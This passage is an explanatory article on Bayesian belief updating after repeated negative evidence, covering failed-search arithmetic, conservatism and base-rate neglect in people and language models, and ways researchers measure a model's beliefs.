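# How well language models update their beliefs over many turns of negative evidence

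## What a run of failures should do to a belief

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. Developers can connect a model to tools that search files, run code or query a database, and let it choose one step after another until a task is done. A model used this way is called an agent. Many steps in a long task end in failure, such as when a file is not in the folder searched or a suspected line of code turns out to be harmless. Negative evidence is an observation like these, in which a search does not find its target or a hypothesis fails a test. Probability theory determines how far each such observation should move a belief, so researchers can score models against that standard.

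Suppose an online shop's nightly payment job sometimes crashes, and an agent gets the code, the logs and a list of four suspects: a library upgraded last week, a time limit set too low, a wrong time zone and a full disk. It checks them one at a time, and the first three checks find nothing wrong. How sure should the agent now be of the fourth suspect, and how sure that the cause is on the list at all? Both questions are about how probability moves within the hypothesis space, which is the set of possible answers still under consideration.

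### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

Priors are easy to adopt without noticing. Programmers often look for the change that introduced a bug by bisection. They test the version halfway between one that works and one that fails, discard half of the history, and repeat. *BISCEPTER* (2026), which presents a tool for such searches in large system software, points out that testing the midpoint treats every change as equally likely to have caused the bug, and that real bug histories contradict this. The tool instead bases its prior on earlier bugs, using how far the change that caused each bug was from the newest change when the bug was reported.

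Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a hypothesis with probability p are p/(1−p). A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing P(E | H) for the probability of evidence E given hypothesis H, and ¬H for "H is false",

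P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)].

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2/3, to the time limit being the cause. It searches the log for slow requests and finds none. Because the log records only a sample of requests, the search would find none one time in four even if the time limit were the cause, compared with three times in four if it were not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/3, which lowers the odds to 2/9 and the probability to 2/11, about 0.18.

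The prior is more open to dispute than the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that people who disagree about the prior can still agree about the likelihoods, for instance when they know how often a test misfires. Experimenters who want to isolate a mistake in updating therefore usually state the likelihoods outright. In real work nobody states them, so the agent has to work out what it would have seen if the hypothesis were false.

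Even a strong model can change its belief in response to a result that is not evidence either way. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of twelve candidate causes for a simulated robot's bad driving and a budget for buying measurements, but hid the code. Two faults together caused the bad driving: a steering correction set ten times too low and a missing cap on the speed command. Opus bought a run on a long straight, saw that the speed peaked at the rated limit of 0.6 metres per second, and concluded that the missing cap was unlikely. But a later line of the code limits the final speed, so the robot peaks at 0.6 with or without the cap. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the belief should not have changed. Opus then wrongly named the low steering correction as the only cause, with a confidence of 0.5.

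That is a single run, but Dan's larger experiment is consistent with it. Dan showed Opus 5.5, GPT 6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 sets of measurements that together matched only the true cause. The models named that cause on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they were also given a table of what the simulator would show under every hypothesis, they named it on 89 to 94. On these tasks, then, the models could compare observations with predictions but lacked the predictions until they were given the table.

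Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds of a hypothesis after the evidence equal its log odds before, plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. In an example from LessWrong's *odds technical explanation*, a probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, or from −1 bit to +2 bits, so the evidence was worth 3 bits. The same evidence always changes the log odds by the same amount, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. Halving the odds lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.33, but lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.98. The log-odds scale therefore makes it clear how much too little (conservatism) or too much (overreaction) a reasoner has updated.

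### Ruled out, weakened, or not found

Some results rule a hypothesis out. Suppose the agent restores the old library and the payment job crashes exactly as before. This result had probability zero under the hypothesis that the crash requires the upgrade, so the likelihood ratio and the posterior are both zero. No later evidence can raise the posterior, because zero times anything is zero. An agent that assigns zero probability to a hypothesis that is only improbable therefore can't recover from the mistake, even if all its later updates are correct.

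Most results only weaken a hypothesis, as the clean log did, but enough of them can come close to refuting it. When results are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Inductive Logic*). Three such results with a ratio of 1/3 each give a combined ratio of 1/27, which lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.04. One strong result in its favour could still make the hypothesis probable again.

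A failed search needs separate treatment because the target may have been there all along. The agent searches the code for the place where the time zone is set and gets no match, but the setting might sit in a configuration file that the search skipped. Let p be the probability that the target is in the searched place and q the chance that the search detects it if it is there. Two things could produce a failure. Either the target is there and the search missed it, with probability p(1−q), or the target is elsewhere, with probability 1−p. The total is 1−pq, and the new probability that the target is in the searched place is

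p' = p(1−q) / (1−pq).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, this gives 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The failed search multiplies the odds for the searched place by a likelihood ratio of 1−q, here 0.2. A failed search rules the place out if q = 1 and changes nothing if q = 0. The probability of every other place is multiplied by 1/(1−pq). A place that started out very likely can still be the most likely one after a decent search fails. For example, with p = 0.95 and q = 0.8, p' is still 0.79.

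The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009 with 228 people aboard, depended on the value of q. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the probability map they drew up after two years of failed searches, which represented the wreck's possible positions as 75,000 points. For each failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. Where sonar had swept the seabed, they put the chance of detection at 0.9, so a point there kept a tenth of its probability before rescaling. Aircraft and ships had also searched for six days without finding debris. This seemed so odd to the team that they gave a probability of 0.7 to that search having been ineffective for reasons they did not know.

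Ships had earlier listened for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. The team estimated that the sensors had a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range, and that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. The chance of hearing at least one beacon is 0.92 if they survive or fail independently, and 0.72 if they survive or fail together. A weighted average gave 0.77, so points near the ships' tracks kept 0.23 of their weight. In April 2011, after one week of searching, the searchers found the wreck in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon gave no signal even on a full battery. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that the searchers would not have found the plane if they had assumed the covered area was empty.

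Stone and colleagues doubted at the time that the beacons were working, and they drew a second map that assumed the beacons had failed. In hindsight they thought it would have been better to use one joint distribution for the wreck's location and whether the beacons worked. The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that a joint distribution would have covered both a failed beacon and a working one that the ships didn't hear.

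The difference matters most when a search is repeated. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 again, a second failure lowers the probability that the target is there from 0.17 to 0.04 if misses are independent. If instead the tool has a 0.8 chance of always working and a 0.2 chance of never working, the first failure still leaves 0.17, but it also raises the probability that the tool is broken from 0.2 to 0.33. Further failures with the same tool add nothing, because after the first one either the tool is broken or the target is elsewhere, and the search will fail in both cases.

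Agents often face low values of q. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, describes a calendar search with a documented limit of five events. When the search returned five, the model assumed that it had seen them all. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that tools usually fail silently and that agents treat an empty reply as data. An empty reply from a broken tool has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change any belief. The agent need not give up on the source, though. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that trace faults in cloud services, one cause of wrong diagnoses was that some models abandoned a whole line of evidence after one failed or empty query.

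### A letter in one of eight drawers

A run of failed searches has a less obvious effect on a belief than a single failure does. The standard illustration comes from *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). You are looking for a letter that your assistant has put either in your desk, which happens 80% of the time, or somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely, and you are certain to find the letter if you open the right one. You open the drawers in order and have found nothing so far. What are the probabilities now that the letter is in the desk and that it is in the next drawer?

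If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first i drawers are all empty is (8−i)/8. If it is elsewhere, that chance is 1. For n drawers and a prior L₀ that the letter is in the desk, Bayes' rule gives

L(i) = (n−i)L₀ / (n−iL₀) for the desk as a whole, and

S(i) = L₀ / (n−iL₀) for the next drawer.

The eight drawers share a probability of 0.8, so each has a 0.1 chance of holding the letter. The 0.2 chance that the letter is somewhere else can be treated as two more places with 0.1 each, which you cannot open. That makes ten equally likely places. After i empty drawers, 10−i places are left, and 8−i of them are in the desk.

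| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer | Likelihood ratio of the latest empty drawer | Log odds of "in the desk" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 | 1/10 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 1/9 | 7/8 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 6/7 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 5/7 | 1/7 | 5/6 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1.00 |
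| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | −∞ |

Each empty drawer should make a searcher less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. The chance that it is in the desk falls from 0.8 to 7/9 after one empty drawer, 2/3 after four and 1/3 after seven, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 1/10 to 1/9, 1/6 and 1/3. The two chances are equal after seven empty drawers because only one drawer is left. None of the 61 students whom Falk and colleagues first tested got the numbers right.

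A quick calculation tends to miss the ratios in the fourth column, which fall with each empty drawer. The first empty drawer is weak evidence against the desk, because a letter in the desk would be in one of the other seven drawers with probability 7/8. By the seventh drawer, a letter in the desk has only two places left, so finding that drawer empty has a ratio of 1/2. In bits, the first drawer is worth 0.19 and the seventh is worth 1. The seven ratios multiply to 1/8, which lowers the odds on the desk from 4 to 1/2, and an empty eighth drawer rules the desk out. The drawers are therefore not independent pieces of evidence about the desk, and an agent that subtracts the same amount for each failure will lose too little confidence towards the end.

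A constant likelihood ratio is right for a searcher who forgets where she has looked. Falk and colleagues describe an absent-minded professor who opens drawers at random and immediately loses track of which ones she has tried. Each empty drawer then has a ratio of 7/8, no matter how many came before it. After seven empty drawers, the probability that the letter is in the desk is still 0.61, a slower decline than in the orderly search, and the chance of finding it in the next drawer has dropped from 0.10 to 0.08. An agent that keeps no record of the folders it has opened is in the same position.

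The two problems also combine. If you notice the letter only 80% of the time when you open the right drawer, the prior probability that it is in the desk and you miss it in a full search of all eight drawers is 0.16, and the prior probability that it was never there is 0.2. After a full search fails, the probability that the letter is in the desk is therefore 4/9, whereas with perfect detection it would be zero.

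### The answer that is not on the list

The answer to the desk problem depends on the 20% assigned to "somewhere else". Falk and colleagues compare the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Because his prior is 1, no run of failures can lower his belief that the pearl is in one of the busts. Each failure instead raises the probability for the next bust, from 1/6 to 1/5 after the first and eventually to 1 for the last bust. A sceptic who had given Holmes's theory an even chance would assign the last bust a probability of 1/7 after seeing the other five broken without finding the pearl.

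When a result eliminates an option, every remaining option's probability is multiplied by the same factor so that the total is 1 again. On a closed list, each elimination therefore makes the remaining options more probable. If the list includes "none of these", that entry grows too, and it keeps growing because checking the listed options can't eliminate it. Even a small initial probability can become large. If twelve suspects start at 0.08 each and "none of these" starts at 0.04, then after eleven eliminations the last suspect has a probability of 2/3 and "none of these" has 1/3. Without that entry, the last suspect's probability would be 1, despite no direct evidence against them.

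*Inductive Logic* treats a posterior calculated against only the known alternatives as an upper bound, because an alternative that nobody has thought of might explain the evidence better. The entry also explains that "none of these" is awkward to use in practice because one can seldom calculate its likelihood. The calculation is easy in the desk problem, since the drawer is certain to be empty if the letter is elsewhere. But nobody can say how probable a particular log line would be if the payment job were crashing for a reason that no one has imagined. How much probability to reserve for "none of these" is a matter of judgement, and reserving none is usually a worse judgement than reserving some.

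*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes an agent for technical troubleshooting that keeps a weight for each candidate cause, including an "other cause" candidate that reserves some weight for explanations missing from the list. An informative answer multiplies each weight by a factor for how well the answer fits that cause, and the program then rescales the weights. An answer of "I don't know" leaves the weights unchanged, as a likelihood ratio of 1 requires. "Other cause" can never be the final diagnosis, but the agent may add concrete causes to the list, one at a time, if it quotes the answer that supports each one.

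Models left to themselves often reserve too little probability for the possibility that none of the listed options is right. *CLEAR* (2026) replaced the correct option in medical multiple-choice questions with "None of the above". Models tended to pick one of the wrong answers instead, including the largest open models tested, such as Qwen-2.5 72B from 2024. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which had no correct diagnosis among the options. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, also did poorly, choosing "None of the above" in 4 of those 18 cases and in none of the other 52. Microsoft-Decision-1 chose it in 3 of the 18 and 2 of the 52. A model called Laya chose it in 9 of the 18 but also in 32 of the 52, so its higher count reflects indiscriminate use. Eighteen cases is a small sample, and a multiple-choice question tests whether a model has a reserve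 at the start, but not whether the reserve grows as options are ruled out.

### What a model's "belief" is

For a person, a probability of this kind is a degree of confidence. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has anything that deserves the name, but the arithmetic requires only a number that can be inferred with some consistency from the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for such a number in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked models 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred one hidden degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In their statistical model, the log odds of taking an action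 increase linearly with the log odds of the belief.

The predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The probability that a strong model stated outright was a fairly good measure of the hidden number. One stated number is still weak evidence of a belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who would also require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across contexts and a role in what the model does. "Belief" here means the degree of confidence that best accounts for a model's answers and choices, without implying anything about experience. The unknown fact in each of Smolin and Wilder's cases could only be true or false, so one number per case was enough. The payment job needs a number for each suspect and another for "something else".

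## Conservatism, base-rate neglect and overreaction over many turns

A reasoner can end up with a belief that is too high or too low by giving the wrong weight to either the evidence or the prior. In a long task, underweighting the evidence slows learning, but a reasoner that underweights the prior can stop learning altogether. Experimental economists separate the two mistakes with an equation that David Grether introduced in 1980 for human judgement, and it applies equally well to a language model.

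### One equation with two weights

On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the prior. Grether's equation puts a weight on each term:

posterior log odds = a × prior log odds + b × log likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule is the case a = b = 1. A reasoner with b below 1 updates less than the evidence warrants, which is conservatism, and one with b above 1 updates more than it warrants, which is overreaction. A reasoner with a below 1 gives the prior too little weight, which is base-rate neglect, and at a = 0 it ignores the prior. There is no accepted name for a above 1, which Benjamin calls rare in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a survey of experiments on people. He uses the two weights only to describe people's answers and does not assume that anyone carries out this calculation.

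Suppose the agent with the crashing payment job tests one possible cause and finds nothing wrong, and that this result is eight times as probable if it is not the cause as if it is. The likelihood ratio is then 1/8, or −3 bits. In log-odds, a prior of 0.8 is +2 bits and a prior of 0.2 is −2 bits.

| Weights | Posterior from a prior of 0.8 | Posterior from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.33 | 0.03 |
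| Conservatism (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Base-rate neglect (a = 0.5, b = 1) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Overreaction (a = 1, b = 1.5) | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Base-rate neglect makes a belief fall too far when the evidence contradicts the prior, as overreaction does. When the evidence agrees with the prior, base-rate neglect leaves the belief too high, as conservatism does.

Base-rate neglect can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, imagine a disease that 5% of people have and a test that is right 90% of the time. A negative result should lower the probability of disease to below 1%, but someone who ignores the base rate will answer 10%, twice the probability before the test. Benjamin and colleagues find a milder form of this error in data that Griffin and Tversky published in 1992. People were told that a coin had a 90% chance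 of favouring heads, and then that it had landed heads in 6 of 10 spins. Their median estimate fell to 70%, when it should have risen to 95%.

An experimenter can isolate b by starting from even odds, because the prior log odds are then zero and so is the term containing a. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 isolates a in the same way. Ignoring one weight distorts the estimate of the other. When Benjamin and colleagues assumed that Griffin and Tversky's participants had weighed the evidence correctly, their estimates of a ranged from −1.51 to 1.93. When they allowed for underweighted evidence, all but one of the estimates lay between 0 and 1.

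### The same weights at every turn

Now let the reasoner take its latest belief as the prior for the next result. Write x(n) for the log odds after n failures and ℓ for the log likelihood ratio of each failure, which is the same every time. Then

x(n) = a·x(n−1) + bℓ.

Substituting the equation into itself gives

x(n) = aⁿ·x(0) + bℓ(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = aⁿ·x(0) + bℓ(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a).

A failure from k turns ago keeps only a fraction aᵏ of its original weight. If a is between 0 and 1, the starting belief's weight, aⁿ, shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the log odds tend to bℓ/(1 − a). With b = 1, an endless run of failures therefore carries no more weight than 1/(1 − a) failures counted in full.

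If a = 0.9 and b = 1, the starting odds are even, and each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, the accumulated evidence approaches ten failures' worth. The odds then approach 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the belief never falls below about 26%.

| Failures | Bayes | Conservatism (a = 1, b = 0.5) | Base-rate neglect (a = 0.9, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
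| 20 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 0.26 |

The conservative reasoner needs twice as many failures as a Bayesian to reach any given belief, but it eventually reaches it. The base-rate neglecter is closer to Bayes for the first ten turns and then stops learning, so it would score better than the conservative reasoner on a short test.

The neglecter is also easily swayed. Suppose that after 50 failures, one result favours the hypothesis by 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule the belief rises from 0.5% to 2%, but the neglecter's belief jumps from 26% to 61%. Benjamin and colleagues show that, in general, such a reasoner is too uncertain on average yet changes its mind too much, and its beliefs keep fluctuating however much evidence it receives.

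A weight above 1 on the prior instead produces entrenchment. With a = 1.1 and the same failures, a reasoner that starts below 74% abandons the hypothesis too fast, while one that starts at 80% grows more confident with every failure. After ten failures it reaches 87%, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered it to 58%.

With more than two hypotheses, a reasoner of this kind raises each prior probability to the power a, multiplies by the likelihood raised to the power b, and rescales. Base-rate neglect then pulls the probabilities of all the hypotheses towards equality. Hypotheses that earlier tests had made less likely regain probability, though one at exactly zero stays there. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. Suppose two hypotheses have a probability of 0.5 each, and the reasoner splits the second into two variants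 at 0.25 each. With a = 0.5, a completely uninformative result lowers the first hypothesis to 0.41. Without the split, it would have stayed at 0.5.

### Starting again from the whole record

The derivation fails if the reasoner returns to the original prior at each turn and weighs all the evidence together. The reasoner's log odds are then a·x(0) + b·nℓ, so a is applied only once, however long the task is. In the example with even starting odds, a = 0.9 has no effect, and the belief after 50 failures is the correct 0.5%. With a starting belief of 0.8, the final belief would be 1.8% instead of the correct 2.0%. Benjamin calls this reasoner "pooling" and one who updates turn by turn "acceptive".

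A reasoner that pools the evidence can still get worse as the record grows if b falls with the amount of evidence, as it does in people according to Benjamin's survey. Such a reasoner has trouble weighing a large sample, but it doesn't carry errors from one turn into the next.

A language model's input at each turn usually includes the conversation so far, so the model could pool all the evidence in it. The conversation may also contain the model's own earlier estimates, which it could adjust instead. An agent that keeps only a summary of its last conclusions has to update from those.

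Three manipulations can distinguish a pooling reasoner from a turn-by-turn reasoner, which final accuracy alone cannot do. The first is to reverse the order of the evidence. Suppose five results each favour a hypothesis by 2 to 1 and five count against it by the same ratio. A pooling reasoner who starts at even odds ends at 0.5 in either order. A turn-by-turn reasoner with a = 0.9 ends at 0.24 if the unfavourable results come last and at 0.76 if they come first. The second is to deliver the same results singly or in batches, which affects only the turn-by-turn reasoner if b is constant. The third is to insert a turn with no information, such as a tool call that times out. The pooling reasoner's belief should not change, while the turn-by-turn reasoner's should drift towards even odds.

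Benjamin reports all three biases in people. In an experiment by Troutman and Shanteau, people saw two white beads drawn from one of two boxes and put the probability that they came from a particular box at 69.9% on average. The experimenter then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. Kraemer and Weber showed some people three signals of one kind and two of the other as a single sample, and others the same five signals as two samples. The two groups' average answers differed, though only marginally. Shu and Wu found that people's beliefs after ten signals depended on whether they saw them one, two or five at a time.

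Benjamin tentatively concludes that people update turn by turn, but experiments on the order of signals have had mixed results. Several found that the latest signals count most, as *a* < 1 implies. Others found that the earliest signals count more than those in the middle, which *a* < 1 can't produce. One explanation is that people discount evidence against what they already believe.

### Poker chips and playing cards

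The term "conservatism" comes from experiments that the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students ran at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes one of them, by Lawrence Phillips and Edwards. Five students saw a bag chosen from ten, each holding 100 poker chips. Some bags held mostly red chips and the others mostly blue, with 60 or 70 chips in the majority colour. The students knew that number and how many bags there were of each type. The experimenter drew 20 chips one at a time, returned each to the bag, and asked after every draw how probable each type of bag was. Each student went through 24 sequences.

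With 70–30 bags, each chip should multiply the odds by 7/3 or 3/7. Four of the five students answered as if the majority share were between 50% and 56%. The answers fitted a rule in which the student raises the likelihood ratio to a power b below 1.

Part of the effect came from the way people had to answer. In a follow-up with 15 students, Edwards and Mary Ann Price Swain had one group express probabilities by distributing 100 washers over two pegs. Individual values of b in that group ranged from 0.15 to 0.31. They ranged from 0.21 to 0.60 among students who stated odds aloud, and from 0.17 to 0.76 among those who set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. People may dislike giving answers close to 0 or 1, and correct probabilities approach those limits quickly as evidence accumulates. Benjamin argues that this reluctance can't explain the whole effect, because people give different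 answers to problems with the same correct answer. They are less confident after 10 signals for one hypothesis and 7 for the other than after 3 for one and none for the other, although a lead of three is equally strong evidence in both cases.

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which conservatism stayed constant as the data accumulated and was smaller when each chip was less informative.

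These were small samples, but later work supports the main finding. Benjamin pooled estimates from experiments in which people updated after each signal, and found an average b of 0.53 and an average a of 0.88, so people tend to underweight both the evidence and the prior. If one person kept these weights throughout, an endless run of failures would count for only 0.53/(1 − 0.88), or about 4.4, failures at full weight. This extrapolates from averages, and individuals varied widely. In several of the experiments, between a third and a half of the participants did not change their estimates at all after a signal. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, found that some people nearly ignored the base rate, some used it correctly and some reported only the base rate.

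The weights also depend on the situation. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025), people learned the prior from a grid of black and white squares, which they saw for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. After the brief view, they put less weight on the prior and more on the evidence. A model's weights might likewise differ between a prior stated in the prompt and one it has to guess, so an estimate of *a* from one task shouldn't be applied to another.

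### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Nearly all of the chip experiments used fairly strong signals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that when earlier experiments gave people a single symmetric signal, it was always at least 60% accurate. They suspected that the usual finding of conservatism would reverse for less accurate signals. They reasoned that people often know which direction a signal should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they pull their estimate of that strength towards some middling value. As a result, people overestimate the strength of weak signals and underestimate the strength of strong ones.

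In the first experiment, 500 people saw one card from either a green deck, which had more spades, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds. Both decks were equally likely, so base-rate neglect could not affect the answers. The experimenters varied the mix of suits to produce 16 signal strengths. Write S for the size of the log likelihood ratio, in natural logarithms. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people treat a signal of strength S as if its strength were

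0.88 × S^0.76.

People overreacted to signals that were less than 64% accurate and underreacted to more accurate ones. They treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. This means that b in Grether's equation falls as the evidence gets stronger. A second experiment, with priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, found modest base-rate neglect and the same pattern of overreaction and underreaction.

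Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the pattern outside card games. They asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after a basket. Baskets are weak evidence of the final result in the first quarter but become strong evidence by late in the fourth. The fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching from one to the other in the third.

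For betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct probability, they used a property of Bayesian beliefs. The expected sum of squared changes in a belief p must equal the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. In prices from about 260,000 sporting events and 20 years of stock-index options, beliefs moved too much long before the outcome. Close to the outcome, they moved by about the right amount or too little.

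The desk with eight drawers has the same shape as a basketball game, since each empty drawer is stronger evidence than the one before. Putting the card formula through the desk problem, with a = 1, gives a prediction:

| Empty drawers | b for the latest drawer | Correct belief in "in the desk" | Predicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
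| 7 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A searcher of this kind would overreact to each of the first six drawers and slightly underreact to the seventh. This prediction is inferred from an experiment with cards, not desk searches, and it assumes that the searcher notices each empty drawer and knows which hypothesis it supports. Someone who dismisses the early drawers as meaningless would underreact to them instead. The prediction is also not evidence about language models, whose b might vary with strength in some other way or not at all.

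The number of hypotheses may also matter. The chips, cards and desk examples each involve only two. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model of limited attention that predicts overreaction in complex environments. Chan and colleagues describe the matching experimental result, in which people tended to update too little with two possible states and too much with more than two. An agent with a dozen suspects is closer to the second case.

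### One trajectory, two labels

This example uses the same reasoner, with a = 0.9 and b = 1, and the same likelihood ratio of 0.9 for each failure, but the reasoner starts out 80% confident in the hypothesis.

| Failures | Bayesian reference | Reasoner's belief | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.45 | overreaction |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.32 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | conservatism |

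At first the reasoner's favourable prior loses influence too quickly, so the belief falls too fast. Later the failures lose influence too, and the belief stops falling. Although the weights stay the same throughout, an experimenter who scored only turn 10 would report overreaction, one who scored only turn 20 would report nearly perfect updating, and one who scored only turn 50 would report conservatism.

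The choice of reference also affects when the label changes. The table compares each belief with what Bayes' rule gives from the original prior. If the experimenter instead compares each change with the change Bayes' rule gives from the reasoner's own previous belief, the first eight changes are too large, the ninth is almost exactly right and all later ones are too small. In the desk prediction, the two comparisons disagree at the seventh drawer, where the latest change is slightly too small but the belief is still too low.

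Estimating a and b from the whole trajectory avoids the problem if the data include turns on which the belief is still changing. Once the belief levels off, different weights can become indistinguishable. For example, a reasoner with a = 0.95 and b = 0.5 settles at the same 26% as one with a = 0.9 and b = 1, although only the first is conservative about new evidence. An experimenter can tell them apart only from the early turns or from a late result of a different strength.

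## Reading a model's belief and scoring its updates

Estimating the weights a and b requires a number for the model's belief at every turn, but experimenters can't observe that belief directly. They ask the model for the number, compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, have a second model infer it from the first model's written reasoning, or infer it from the first model's actions. Each method has its own errors, and errors that vary from turn to turn can look like a bias in updating.

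### Four ways to read a belief

The simplest way to read a model's belief is to ask for it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probability that the answer to a question was "Yes" and told them to reply with one decimal number between 0 and 1. This works with any model, including one that reasons before it answers. But stated numbers tend to be round. In the examples they list, every answer from two of the three models is a multiple of 5%. Answers this coarse can't show small updates, such as the drop from 80% to 78% that the first empty drawer in the desk problem should cause.

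Token probabilities give a finer measure of a model's belief. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An experimenter can list the hypotheses as options A, B and C and read off the probabilities of the three letters. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) asked each question with K options K times, shifting the options by one place each time so that every option appeared once in every position and the preference cancelled out. This method has no random variation from sampling, but it measures the model's answer before any reasoning about that question.

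Experimenters can also read a model's belief from the probability it gives a whole phrase. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the probability a model gave the words "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier remark about preferring "social observers". They measured the likelihood as the probability of "social observers" after a mention of Austen. A phrase's probability also depends on how natural its wording is, so a true but oddly worded statement can have a very low probability.

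A second model can judge the reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a list of another model's reasoning steps and had it fill in a probability after each one. The prompt asked for GPT-4o's own assessment as an independent observer, so the numbers measure how persuasive the text is to a reader. GPT-4o could also see the later steps when it scored the earlier ones. Its scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of three other models and two people. This shows that readers agree about the text, but it doesn't show that the text matches the belief behind the reasoning model's answer.

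Finally, researchers can infer a model's beliefs from its actions. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models propose batches of laboratory experiments and counted how often each ingredient appeared. It then mixed these frequencies with a uniform distribution so that no ingredient had a probability of zero. With 12 ligands to choose from and five experiments in a batch, even a ligand that appears in all five gets a probability of only 6/17, or about 0.35. A model may also try an ingredient because it is uncertain about it, and this method would count that choice as confidence.

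Akke and colleagues compared these numbers with a judge model's and found a correlation of 0.76. Some agreement was to be expected because the judge had read the proposals as well as the reasoning, although the judge often gave substantial probability to options the model had not chosen.

### Whether stated beliefs predict decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities that models state could be the beliefs behind their decisions. The models were GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model saw 200 cases in each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

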